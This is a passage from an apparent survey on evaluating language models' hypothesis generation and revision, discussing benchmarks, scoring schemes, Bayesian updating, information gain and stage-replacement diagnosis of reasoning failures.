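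RECV, introduced by Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), applies a similar format to claims in text. It pairs claims with evidence in three datasets and labels the kind of reasoning each verdict requires. Three proprietary models could handle deductive cases but consistently failed on abductive ones, and writing out a rationale did not always help. An earlier version, *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), found the same pattern for ChatGPT on two small datasets, one from Wikipedia and one of real rumours.

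A model may handle evidence that settles a claim but mishandle evidence that only makes it more likely, so it is useful to test the two kinds of evidence separately. However, a verdict on a claim depends on both the evidence and what the model had already learned. A model may have learned in training that a rumour was false and reject it without using the evidence. An evaluator can measure the effect of this earlier learning by first asking for a verdict on the claim without the evidence.

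### Judging a change or judging plausibility

He and Chen think that asking whether evidence strengthens a hypothesis gives more consistent labels than asking whether the hypothesis is plausible. There is a good theoretical reason to agree. Suppose two annotators disagree about how common leaks are, so one starts with a confidence of 0.3 in a leak and the other with 0.6. They give opposite answers when asked whether a leak is the likelier explanation, but both say that a running water meter strengthens the leak hypothesis, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both.

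The 62.34% disagreement rate that He and Chen cite is weaker support than it seems. The 1,365 explanations behind it come from *WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020) and give reasons for reading a pronoun a certain way, not causes of events. In "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", for example, "it" refers to the fish because hungry things tend to eat. At least four of the five annotators accepted 992 of the reasons, or 73%.

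The two figures are compatible if the 62.34% includes every reason on which the five annotators were not unanimous. If each annotator independently accepted 82% of the reasons, the five would fail to be unanimous on about 63% of them. Zhang and colleagues later had annotators judge a larger set of 4,095 reasons, which included many poor ones written by a language model, and pairs of annotators agreed 91.5% of the time.

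For δ-NLI, agreement on the five-point ratings was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 to 0.69, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The three raters reached no agreement on 5% to 18% of updates, depending on the type. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 62%, which concerns unanimity among five people, a much stricter condition than some agreement among three. The studies also used different material, so comparing them doesn't show which question gives more consistent labels. That would require asking the same annotators both questions about the same hypotheses.

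Annotators may disagree in their judgments of change because they have different rival hypotheses in mind. A running water meter is strong evidence for a leak over a spilled glass, but not over a hose left running indoors, which would also turn the meter. Naming the rival in the item should remove much of this disagreement.

Medical educators have long used an exam called the script concordance test. Each item gives a short case, a diagnosis under consideration and a new finding, and the candidate rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same items. The panel's most common answer earns full credit, and the others earn credit in proportion to how many panellists chose them. If six of ten panellists choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, these answers earn 1, 0.5 and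 0.17.

This format scores both direction and rough size, and it suits findings whose exact probabilities nobody knows. But it rewards agreement with the panel even when the panel is wrong. If five panellists choose +1 and four choose −1, a candidate who chooses −1 still earns 0.8. Such a split probably means the item is ambiguous, and an evaluator should drop it or investigate why the panel disagreed. A language model could also earn partial credit by always choosing mild answers, so it is worth reporting how often the model uses each point on the scale.

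### Looking for evidence that could refute a hypothesis

In all these formats, the evaluator supplies the evidence. A model can also show skill at validation by finding an observation that would expose a false hypothesis.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can refute false hypotheses about computer programs. Its benchmark, REFUTE, has 324 incorrect programs that people submitted to programming contests. In each case, the hypothesis is that the program solves its problem, and the model must produce a valid input for which the program gives the wrong output. The researchers check the answer by running the program and a correct solution on that input. They removed programs that random inputs could break, so that a model would have to reason about the code.

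OpenAI's o3-mini found a counterexample for at most 9.3% of the programs, even when the researchers gave it the correct solution. Judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 49% of the problems those programs were meant to solve. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar gap, with 8.6% against 44%. These were among the best models of early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The comparison is also uneven, because the solving rate is an estimate from ratings and the researchers deliberately chose programs with subtle errors. Still, the results show that how well a model produces solutions is a poor predictor of how well it finds faults in them.

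The models were told that every program was wrong, so they had to find discriminating evidence but never had to decide whether to reject the hypothesis. Including correct programs would also test that decision and reveal models that claim to find faults in every program.

A single counterexample refutes a universal claim about a program, but most scientific evidence is less decisive. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that gathers such evidence while limiting false positives. It starts from a null hypothesis, for example that the gene ZAP70 does not regulate production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells release. One language model agent designs an experiment that could refute the null, another model checks that the experiment is relevant, and a second agent runs it, in practice by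 analysing existing data. This produces a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if the null is true.

POPPER converts each p-value p into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null is true:

e = κ · p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The system multiplies the e-values and rejects the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate. The false positive rate stays at or below α even though the system decides after each experiment whether to continue.

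In the ZAP70 example, the first experiment gave a p-value of 1, which with κ at 0.5 is an e-value of 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088 and an e-value of about 5.3, bringing the product to 2.67. The third experiment failed to run. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047, and the reported product rose to 30.78, above the threshold of 20 for a 5% false positive rate. Multiplying the e-values of only the three completed experiments gives about 61, so the system seems to have entered the failed experiment as a p-value of 1, which halves the total. This is cautious, but it counts an experiment that produced no evidence as slightly unfavourable to the hypothesis.

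The guarantee depends on two assumptions that matter for any validation test. The first is that nobody used the data to choose the experiment and that the agents' training was independent of the data. Independence is hard to ensure for public biological datasets because a language model may have been trained on papers that analysed them. The second is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every experiment is also true. This may not hold for the second ZAP70 experiment, which looked for a correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. The two could be correlated because both are active in the same immune cells, even if neither regulates the other. A tiny p-value would rule out chance but not this explanation.

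Nine biostatisticians and computational biologists validated hypotheses about as well as POPPER but took roughly ten times as long. However, POPPER can't show that a hypothesis is false. When it can't reject the null, it labels the hypothesis "unvalidated", which could mean that the hypothesis is false or that the experiments were too weak. Testing whether a model can both validate and reject hypotheses would also require hypotheses that it should reject given the evidence.

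### Judging one's own hypotheses

A model may be slower to give up a hypothesis it proposed itself. The studies above hint at this but don't measure it cleanly. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work in which models struggled to recognise their own programs as incorrect, but the models might have struggled with anyone's programs. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 did poorly at telling good reasons from bad ones, and suspected this was because it had written many of the bad ones. But the other untrained models did no better, and all of them scored about the same as always answering "implausible".

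The same problem can affect an answer key. In *Black Swan*, a single annotator worked on each video, so annotators confirmed or rejected their own hypotheses. A generous annotator might accept a guess that was only roughly right, and a model that correctly rejected it would lose credit. If a second person judged a sample of the hypotheses, the results would show how often this happens.

To measure the bias in a model, an evaluator should compare changes in confidence rather than confidence levels. A model presumably proposes hypotheses it finds plausible, so it can reasonably start out more confident in its own. Suppose it assigns 0.7 to its own hypothesis and 0.5 to another model's, and is then given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 against each. Its confidence should fall to 0.32 and 0.17. If it falls to 0.17 for the other model's hypothesis but only to 0.5 for its own, the model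 has made the full warranted change for the other hypothesis and about half of it for its own.

Two models can serve as controls for each other. Each proposes hypotheses, and both judge the full set with no labels showing which model wrote each one. If both discount evidence against the first model's hypotheses, those hypotheses may be harder to refute. If each discounts only the evidence against its own, both are biased towards their own hypotheses. The evaluator can then repeat the test with false labels, telling a model that it wrote a hypothesis when it didn't, to find out whether the bias comes from the model recognising its own ideas or from the label.

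## Testing revision when evidence arrives over time or must be sought

The tests described so far give a model one new piece of evidence and score a single update. Physicians and engineers usually receive evidence in stages, and at each stage they must decide whether to keep their current hypothesis and, often, what to look for next.

Salimi and colleagues classify benchmarks by whether the model receives the evidence all at once, in a sequence the evaluator has fixed, or only in response to its queries.

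| Delivery | What the model decides | What the final score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Its answer | Forming or choosing a hypothesis, with no revision to observe |
| In a fixed order | Its answer after each instalment | The same abilities, plus revising the answer |
| At the model's request | What to ask, when to stop, and its answer | All of these abilities, plus choosing evidence and knowing when there is enough |

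Presenting evidence in a fixed order is best for studying revision, because every model receives the same evidence at the same time and a wrong answer can't be due to a badly chosen question. Running the same cases in two modes, with the evidence given all at once and in instalments, would be even more useful. If a model did better with all the evidence at once, its early answers in the other mode probably hindered its later ones. AbductionBench doesn't allow this comparison, because each of its datasets uses only one mode. Of the six that reveal evidence over several turns, five let the model ask for it and one delivers it in a fixed order.

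### Naming an attacker in instalments

The fixed-order dataset comes from the computer security benchmark in *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025). The model must identify the hacking group behind some attacks from a description that leaves out the group's name. Salimi and colleagues turned 57 such cases, covering 39 groups, into episodes of four to six turns. Each case has 15 to 25 items of evidence about the group's profile and motives, its techniques and its known incidents. The items arrive in their original order, usually four per turn, and the model names one group after each turn. It can see all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers, but it can't ask for more evidence, change the order or stop early. An LLM judge checks the answers because groups go by several names (Sednit is also APT28).

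Eight models each worked through 50 cases, for a total of 400 episodes. In 78.5% of them, the model named the same group at every turn. Models moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only 7 episodes, and from right to wrong in 2. Gemini-3.8-Flash rose from 40% correct after the first turn to 44% after the last, and GPT-5.6-Luna from 24% to 30%. The other six models ended with the same accuracy they had after the first turn. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes but never named the right group.

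Some of this persistence was correct. The eight models' final accuracies add up to 79 right answers. Since 7 episodes went from wrong to right and 2 went from right to wrong, 74 must have been right after the first turn (79 − 7 + 2). In 72 of those, the model also finished with the right answer, so it had no reason to change. Of the 326 episodes that began with a wrong answer, only 7, about 2%, ended with the right one, and in at least 242 the model never changed its answer.

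### Whether the later evidence gave a reason to change

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence and don't update it. That conclusion follows only if the later evidence could distinguish the model's answer from the correct one, which the test doesn't establish.

Alam and colleagues print one case that shows the problem. Its second item names three families of malware, and the correct answer is the group APT41. The last three items say that the group had hundreds of targets in various regions and industries, that its campaigns continued through October 2024, and that Google has published related technical indicators. Much of this could be true of many groups. At four items per turn, a model would see the malware names in the first turn. If it recognised them, it would have no reason to change its answer later, and if it didn't,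 it would learn little from the final turn. Other cases may have more revealing evidence at the end, but nobody has labelled the items to find out.

The models may also have lacked the knowledge to identify some groups from any evidence. When Alam and colleagues supplied each description in one piece, GPT-5 named the right group in 39% of 100 cases. The comparison is rough because the models and the selection of cases differed, but it suggests that many of the wrong answers would have been wrong even if the models had not already given an early answer. An easy way to check would be to give the newer models all the evidence for each of the same 57 cases at once.

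A single name per turn also hides changes in confidence. If a model's confidence in one group falls from 90% to 55%, it has responded strongly to the evidence but still gives the same answer.

A better control would be to label how strongly each item favours the true group over the model's answer, then present the same items in different orders. The wet floor example shows why order matters. The table uses the likelihood ratios from the previous section and assumes the three observations are independent once the cause is known.

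| Turn | Strongest evidence first | Confidence in the leak | Strongest evidence last | Confidence in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.30 | | 0.30 |
| 1 | The meter runs | 0.87 | The water bill arrives | 0.30 |
| 2 | The damp detector is inconclusive | 0.89 | The damp detector is inconclusive | 0.34 |
| 3 | The water bill arrives | 0.89 | The meter runs | 0.89 |

In the first order, a model gets full marks if it answers correctly after the first turn and never changes its answer. In the second order, it should answer "spill" for two turns and then switch to "leak", so a model that keeps its first answer fails. If a model's final accuracy is the same in both orders, it probably isn't anchoring.

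The labels should also record which items overlap. In the APT41 case, two items list the same malware, and a model that counted them as separate evidence would become too confident. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) lists this error among the things a grader should look for when a model revises a diagnosis.

### Two studies that control the evidence

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) came close to this control in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. Their benchmark has about 96,000 episodes from three areas of biology. Each episode presents a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell, and then reveals up to 16 related experimental results one at a time. After each result, the model gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. An experiment the model never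 sees determines whether the hypothesis counts as true. Experts graded the kinds of evidence by relevance.

The models generally became more confident after supporting results and less confident after refuting ones, but the changes were too large. If a model's updates are the right size, hypotheses whose odds it multiplies by ten should have ten times the odds of being true. Igoe and colleagues measure this relation as a slope on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means the updates are correctly sized. The open model Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first, so its updates were about eight times too large on that scale. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did better but also overreacted. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained with the Brier score had the best slope, 0.89.

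That looks like the opposite of the result for hacking groups, where models hardly changed their answers. Both results could be right, since the biology benchmark supplies the hypothesis, while the security benchmark has the model propose its own and then see its earlier answers at every turn. The later items in the security cases may also have been weak evidence.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, directly tested how seeing an earlier answer affects a model's next one. Models estimated the risk that an intensive-care patient would need mechanical ventilation within 24 hours, using successive snapshots of 2,000 real patients. Each model made the estimate twice, once from the current snapshot alone and once with its previous assessment added. For the main model, Qwen3-8B, adding the previous assessment increased the error in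 46% of 4,580 cases and reduced it in 30%. Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at ranking patients by risk, so a stronger model might make better use of its earlier judgment. But the seven other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, showed the same tendency.

Zeng and Zhang then varied one thing at a time. With the patient's current data fixed, changing the supplied earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. With the earlier estimate fixed, strong signs of worsening raised the new estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. Neutral information changed nothing, and repeated information changed the estimate by less than a point on average. So the model responded to evidence, but the earlier estimate also influenced it. Some influence is reasonable when an earlier estimate summarises facts missing from the current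 data, but that can't explain the effect here because Zeng and Zhang chose the earlier numbers themselves.

### Counting revisions

For fixed-order tests, Salimi and colleagues define the first correct turn as the earliest turn at which the model gives the right answer. They exclude episodes in which it never does, which can make a better model look worse. Suppose one model solves 20 of 50 cases, all at turn 1. Its average first correct turn is 1. Another model solves the same 20 cases at turn 1 and ten more at turn 4, so its average is 2. The second model appears slower only because it also solved harder cases. Evaluators should instead report the share of cases solved by each turn and how often the model later abandoned a right answer.

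Neither figure shows whether a change was reasonable. To judge that, the evaluator needs to know which hypothesis the evidence favours at each turn. The evaluator can then sort the model's responses into four groups.

| | The evidence so far favours another hypothesis | The evidence so far favours the current answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model switches | Justified revision, if it switches to the favoured hypothesis | Unjustified revision |
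| The model keeps its answer | Missed revision | Justified persistence |

A justified revision can still lead to a false answer. In 35 of the 1,000 imaginary houses in the previous section, someone spilled water and the meter was running anyway. Switching from "spill" to "leak" in those houses is a reasonable response to misleading evidence. For the same reason, the 7 episodes that improved and the 2 that got worse in the hacking test may not match the numbers of justified and unjustified revisions.

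The evaluator should divide the number of justified revisions by the number of turns that warranted a change, and the number of unjustified revisions by the number of turns that didn't. A model that never switches would score zero on the first measure, and one that switches at random would do badly on the second. Changing "APT28" to "Sednit", another name for the same group, should not count as a revision.

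When nobody can quantify the evidence, experts can grade a model's revisions on a scale. In the clinical reasoning rubric, a model gets the lowest grade if it ignores important new evidence or revises in the wrong direction. Higher grades require a revision in the right direction, and then one that is also roughly the right size. Graders skip this item if the case presents all the evidence at once, because there is no revision to grade.

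### Letting the model ask

In AbductionBench's five interactive datasets, the tested model has to obtain the evidence itself. Four involve diagnosing patients, and one involves finding faults in cloud computing systems. In three of the medical datasets, GPT-4o-mini plays the patient or examiner. An LLM judge that knows the right answer marks whether each of the tested model's questions or actions is relevant to that answer.

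The share of relevant actions fell as the episode went on for every model, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The Qwen models started at 30% or lower and ended below 10%. Salimi and colleagues caution that only long episodes reach the later steps, and that models tend to take longer over difficult cases and cases they get wrong. This alone could produce a decline. For example, half the episodes might be easy, last five steps and have 60% relevant actions throughout, while the other half are hard, last fifteen steps and have 20% throughout. The overall share would then drop from 40% to 20% after step five, even though no model had become worse at choosing actions. Comparing early and late actions within the same long episodes would remove this effect.

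Only 35% of episodes opened with a relevant question. Those episodes ended with the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. A good first question may help, but a model is also more likely both to ask one and to reach the right diagnosis when it understands the case or when the case is easy.

Relevance to the right answer is also an imperfect measure of how good a question is. If the right answer is that someone spilled water, a judge who knows this may mark a question about the water meter as irrelevant. But the meter is the best thing to ask about for a person who doesn't yet know the cause, since a still meter would nearly rule out a leak.

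### Choosing a test and interpreting its result

A reasoner can understand every possible result of a test and still choose the wrong test. The psychologist Peter Wason's card task is a simple example. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the rule is that if a card has an odd number on one side, it has an uppercase letter on the other. The four cards show 7, an even number, D and d, and the task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to check the rule.

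The answer is 7 and d, because only these could break the rule. Many people choose 7 and D, but D cannot break the rule, which allows an even number with an uppercase letter. Fewer than 10% choose correctly. The difficulty lies in choosing the cards, since anyone who turned over the d and found a 7 would see at once that the rule was false.

Abe and colleagues gave 160 such problems to nine open-weight models. Without examples, the models chose exactly the right cards 12.5% to 70% of the time on rules with arbitrary content like the one above. They did better on rules about what someone must do, such as "a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled", and the larger reasoning models were almost always right on these. The strongest current models may have little trouble with either kind of rule.

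The errors on the rules about duties fitted a tendency to pick whatever the rule mentions better than a tendency to confirm the rule. If the rule ends "the other side is *not* an uppercase letter", D is a correct choice, so a model that only looks for uppercase letters is scored as right. Test sets therefore need rules with and without negations.

Wason's other famous task adds repeated testing. The participant learns that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and proposes further triples to discover it. The rule is "any increasing sequence", but many people suspect something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two". Triples that fit this hypothesis, such as 8, 10, 12, will always get the answer "yes". As *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) points out, only a triple that doesn't fit the hypothesis, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the hypothesis is too narrow. When a hypothesis is too broad, a triple that fits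 it can refute it, so an evaluator shouldn't treat every such test as a mistake.

To score a model's choice of test, the evaluator has to know the model's hypothesis at the time. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) has models alternate between stating their current rule and proposing a triple, so the evaluator can compare each triple with the rule stated before it.

### Information gained per question

The value of a question depends on how much its answer would reduce uncertainty. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits as entropy, which for two hypotheses with probabilities p and 1 − p is

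H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

With two hypotheses, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

At a confidence of 0.3 in the leak, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If the meter runs (probability 0.275), confidence rises to 0.87 and the entropy falls to 0.55. If the meter is still (probability 0.725), confidence falls to 0.08 and the entropy to 0.41. The weighted average is 0.45, so reading the meter has an expected gain of 0.43 bits, compared with zero for waiting for the water bill.

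It would be unfair to score a question by how much a single answer actually reduces entropy. Someone who gives the leak a 5% chance and then finds the meter running should raise that to about 46%. Entropy then rises from 0.29 to 0.99 bits, even though reading the meter was a good idea and the result corrected an overconfident belief.

The evaluator should also calculate the gain from one fixed set of probabilities for all models. Otherwise, a model that overreacts to every answer will seem to ask very informative questions. Igoe and colleagues followed this rule when they had models choose which of 16 experiments to reveal first. Experiments chosen at random gained 0.023 bits on average, and those the models chose when asked directly gained at most 0.062 bits. When a program used the researchers' trained model to calculate the expected gain of every experiment and picked the one with the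 highest, the gain was 0.155 bits.

When the researchers asked that trained model to choose the experiments itself, it did no better than the others, although its probabilities were much better calibrated. So a model can interpret results well and still choose experiments poorly. The size of the program's lead is less certain, because the probabilities used for scoring came from a closely related model. The program was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 in how quickly confidence in the truth rose.

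### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the programming. The model under test designs an experiment and describes it in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the model then decides what to try next. It has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model, and each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt on each task is the standard.

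The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the processor time an expert used to reach their final score divided by the processor time the model needed to match it. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it chose experiments more efficiently than the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

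Separating the roles doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it only designed the experiments.

The multiplier still combines choosing an experiment with interpreting its result, and models seem from the transcripts to be better at choosing. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result is significant, even though the best model beat the experts overall.

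They also tested prediction separately, by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study. The best forecasts' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. This ability affects the choice of experiments, since running one with a predictable result wastes processor time. *rTaste* (2026) tests a similar kind of judgment by having an agent propose and rank five small experiments. A separate program then attempts all five, including those the agent ranked last, so an evaluator can check whether the agent passed over a better option.

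A researcher can succeed at these tasks by raising a score without knowing why a change worked, so success doesn't show that they have found a true explanation. Steady feedback also helps, and someone investigating an unknown cause usually has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

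## Finding the step that fails by supplying the others

TasteVal gave every participant the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill could not affect the scores. An evaluator can similarly take over one step of a model's reasoning by keeping the case fixed, supplying the correct output of that step, and letting the model do the rest. If accuracy recovers, the model was probably failing at that step.

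### How the procedure works

*ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions about images, calls this procedure stage replacement. The evaluator replaces the model's description of an image with a correct one, lets the model write the rest of its answer, and records how much accuracy improves. In a separate run, the model keeps its own description but receives the correct medical knowledge. The stage whose replacement improves accuracy most is the most likely bottleneck.

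In abductive reasoning, an evaluator can't always supply the output of one step alone. Each prediction comes from a particular hypothesis, so supplying the predictions means supplying the hypotheses too. Supplying the output of the last step would give away the answer. It is more practical to start with the model doing every step, then supply the outputs in order, adding one each time, until the model does only the last step.

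The table applies this to the wet floor, using an imaginary model that never guesses. Its chances of success at the four steps are independent: 0.8 for gathering the evidence, 0.9 for proposing the causes, 0.5 for making predictions and 0.95 for comparing the predictions with the evidence.

| What the evaluator supplies | What the model still has to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gather evidence, propose causes, predict, compare | 34% |
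| The evidence: a wet floor, and a meter that runs with the taps closed | Propose causes, predict, compare | 43% |
| Also the causes: a leak or a spill | Predict, compare | 48% |
| Also the predictions: a running meter for a leak, a still one for a spill | Compare | 95% |

Each accuracy is the product of the model's chances of success at the steps it still has to do. Dividing one row's accuracy by the next row's therefore gives the model's chance of success at the step the evaluator first supplies in that next row. For prediction, this is 48/95, or about 0.5.

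Subtracting one row's accuracy from the next can mislead. Suppose the model's chance of proposing the right causes were also 0.5. Supplying the causes would then raise accuracy from 24% to 48%, and supplying the predictions as well would raise it to 95%. The second gain is about twice as large in points, although the model is equally weak at both steps. The first gain is smaller because the model still fails at prediction half the time.

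Unlike the earlier formula for coverage and selection, which needs only a single run, this procedure compares several runs of the same case.

### Gene networks with one hidden fault

Gogleva and colleagues used the procedure to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 medium-difficulty gene networks but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Each network simulates 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals that act on the genes, and three measurable traits. All the names are invented, so a model can't recall the answer from biology. In each network, one gene is stuck on or off, or one signal is stuck on, which pushes at least one trait outside its healthy range.

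A model may run up to 31 experiments. It can block a gene, partly suppress it, drive it to its maximum, or activate a signal, and then sees the three traits. It must name the fault and its type before it can test a repair. Seven models each investigated 60 networks spanning three levels of difficulty, for 420 sessions in total.

All seven models scored higher on repair than on diagnosis. On the medium networks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also repaired all 20 but diagnosed only 35% of them. DeepSeek V3 scored 90% on repair and 20% on diagnosis, and GPT-4o scored 10% on repair and 7.5% on diagnosis. Doing nothing scored 15% on repair, because in three networks the unhealthy trait was so close to its healthy range that random variation could move it back.

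*LUCA*, the paper that introduces the simulation, describes a session in which Opus 4.6 investigated an easier network. The model blocked genes in groups of five, narrowed the search to single genes, and concluded after 21 experiments that gene G012 was stuck on. Blocking G012 brought every trait back to normal, but the real fault was that another gene, G018, was stuck off. The developers added a note in November 2026 that later software fixes may change some of the paper's numbers.

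### Whether the models had the evidence

GPT-4o probably failed some diagnoses because it ran too few experiments. It averaged 7.4 per session and tested only about a quarter of the genes. But GPT-5.1 tested more genes than DeepSeek V3 and still diagnosed fewer of the 60 networks correctly. GPT-5.1 tested 91% of the genes and diagnosed 15% of the networks, while DeepSeek V3 tested 52% and diagnosed 22%.

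Gogleva and colleagues also checked whether the networks could be diagnosed at all. They simulated every possible fault in each network and looked for faults whose readings before any experiment would be within 0.10 of the true fault's. Networks with such look-alikes had 2.3 of them on average. The researchers then simulated every available experiment under the true fault and each look-alike, and counted an experiment as discriminating if the two faults' readings would differ by more than 0.10 on at least one trait.

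Fourteen networks had no look-alikes. In 39 others, experiments could rule out every look-alike, and in 24 of these a single experiment was enough. The other seven had look-alikes that no experiment could fully rule out. Where discriminating experiments existed, they made up about 12 of the 63 available.

Agents encountered discriminating evidence in 91% of the relevant sessions but diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of sessions on the 39 networks. Even if every correct diagnosis came from a session with discriminating evidence, about two-thirds of such sessions still ended with a wrong diagnosis.

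Accuracy was almost the same, 31%, on the 14 networks without look-alikes. In those networks, the readings taken before any experiment are enough to identify the fault if one can work out what readings each fault would produce. The models' low accuracy there suggests that they had trouble working this out.

*LUCA* reports an even clearer example. A signal that is stuck on can look like a gene that is stuck on, but a simple test separates them. If activating the suspected signal changes nothing, the signal was already on. Models ran this test before answering in 36 of the 56 sessions where the fault was a stuck signal. Only one session earned any credit for diagnosis, half a mark for naming the right signal but the wrong type of fault.

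The model tested the true cause in both directions, raising and lowering it, far more often in successful investigations than in failed ones. This may have helped, but a model that already treats the right gene as a likely cause is also likely to test it more thoroughly.

### Questions about a single result

To find out which step of the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues asked the models separate questions, starting with one that left almost nothing to work out. They gave the models two possible faults, the reading each would produce in an experiment, and the actual reading. They also told the models that readings often differ from a correct prediction by up to 0.05. For example, if fault A implies 0.79, fault B implies 0.60 and the reading is 0.61, the answer is B.

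On 69 questions with a conclusive result, six of the models were always right and DeepSeek V3 was right 97% of the time. The researchers then gave the models one of the two faults as their current hypothesis and asked whether to keep it. When the result contradicted the hypothesis, the models revised it 94% to 100% of the time. When the result supported it, six models kept it at least 94% of the time, but DeepSeek V3 kept it only 74%.

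The models did much worse on 43 questions with an inconclusive result. In these questions, the two faults implied readings no more than 0.03 apart, which is less than the stated random variation, so the right answer was "undetermined". Models gave this answer 30% to 53% of the time and otherwise chose one of the faults. When they had a current hypothesis, they recognised the result as uninformative 35% to 63% of the time, and they abandoned the hypothesis on 5 to 13 of the 43 questions, depending on the model.

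A second run changed some scores on the inconclusive questions by up to 14 points, so small differences between models mean little. But every model was far less accurate on these questions than on the conclusive ones.

### Questions about a whole investigation

For the remaining questions, all seven models read the same 43 complete records of real sessions, with a median of 22 experiments per record. Each record covered a different network that had at least one look-alike an experiment could rule out. Opus 4.6 had produced 42 of the records.

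In the easiest version, the prompt named the true fault and a look-alike, and listed the readings each would produce in every experiment. The next version named the two faults but left out the predicted readings. The hardest left out the faults too and asked the model to name the cause. The table compares each model's results on these versions with its accuracy when it investigated the same 43 networks itself.

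| Model | Causes and predictions supplied | Only causes supplied | Neither supplied | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

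The models made only 14 errors in 301 answers when given the predictions, so they could find the decisive result in a long record. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.74, where guessing would give 0.50. The models answered "undetermined" only once in 301 questions.

The gap doesn't depend on how Opus 4.6 investigates. When Gogleva and colleagues repeated both versions with records that Qwen 3.5 had produced, accuracy was 0.84 to 0.95 with the predictions and 0.37 to 0.72 without them.

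The last two columns show the effect of supplying the evidence. GPT-4o rose from 0.09 to 0.37 when given another model's experiments, so gathering evidence was a large part of its problem. Opus 4.6 stayed at 0.58, which is unsurprising because nearly all the records supplied were its own.

### Why the failing step looks like prediction

Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to work out what each possible cause would produce. A two-way split between generation and validation would hide this. The versions with and without predictions both ask a model to judge two given causes against evidence, so both would count as validation. Yet Sonnet 4.6 would appear to validate hypotheses perfectly when given the predictions and to do little better than guess without them. A developer who saw only the result without predictions might train the model to weigh evidence, which it already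 did well when the evidence was conclusive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on planning chemical experiments, avoids this problem by scoring separately how well a model predicts results under rival mechanisms.

The comparison between these two versions has some weaknesses. Only the version with predictions included the warning about random variation. Replies were also limited to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. A model writing out its own predictions for 22 experiments, three traits and two causes would need 132 numbers, which would leave little room for reasoning about them.

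A more serious problem is that predicting the readings requires knowing how the genes affect one another, which the models had to infer from the record. They were like someone who has to learn how plumbing works while looking for a leak. The record may not contain enough information, since the *LUCA* paper acknowledges that different networks can fit the same experiments. The researchers knew the whole network when they determined which experiments were discriminating. Describing the network's connections in the prompt, without giving any predictions, would show whether the models failed to learn the network or failed to reason from it.

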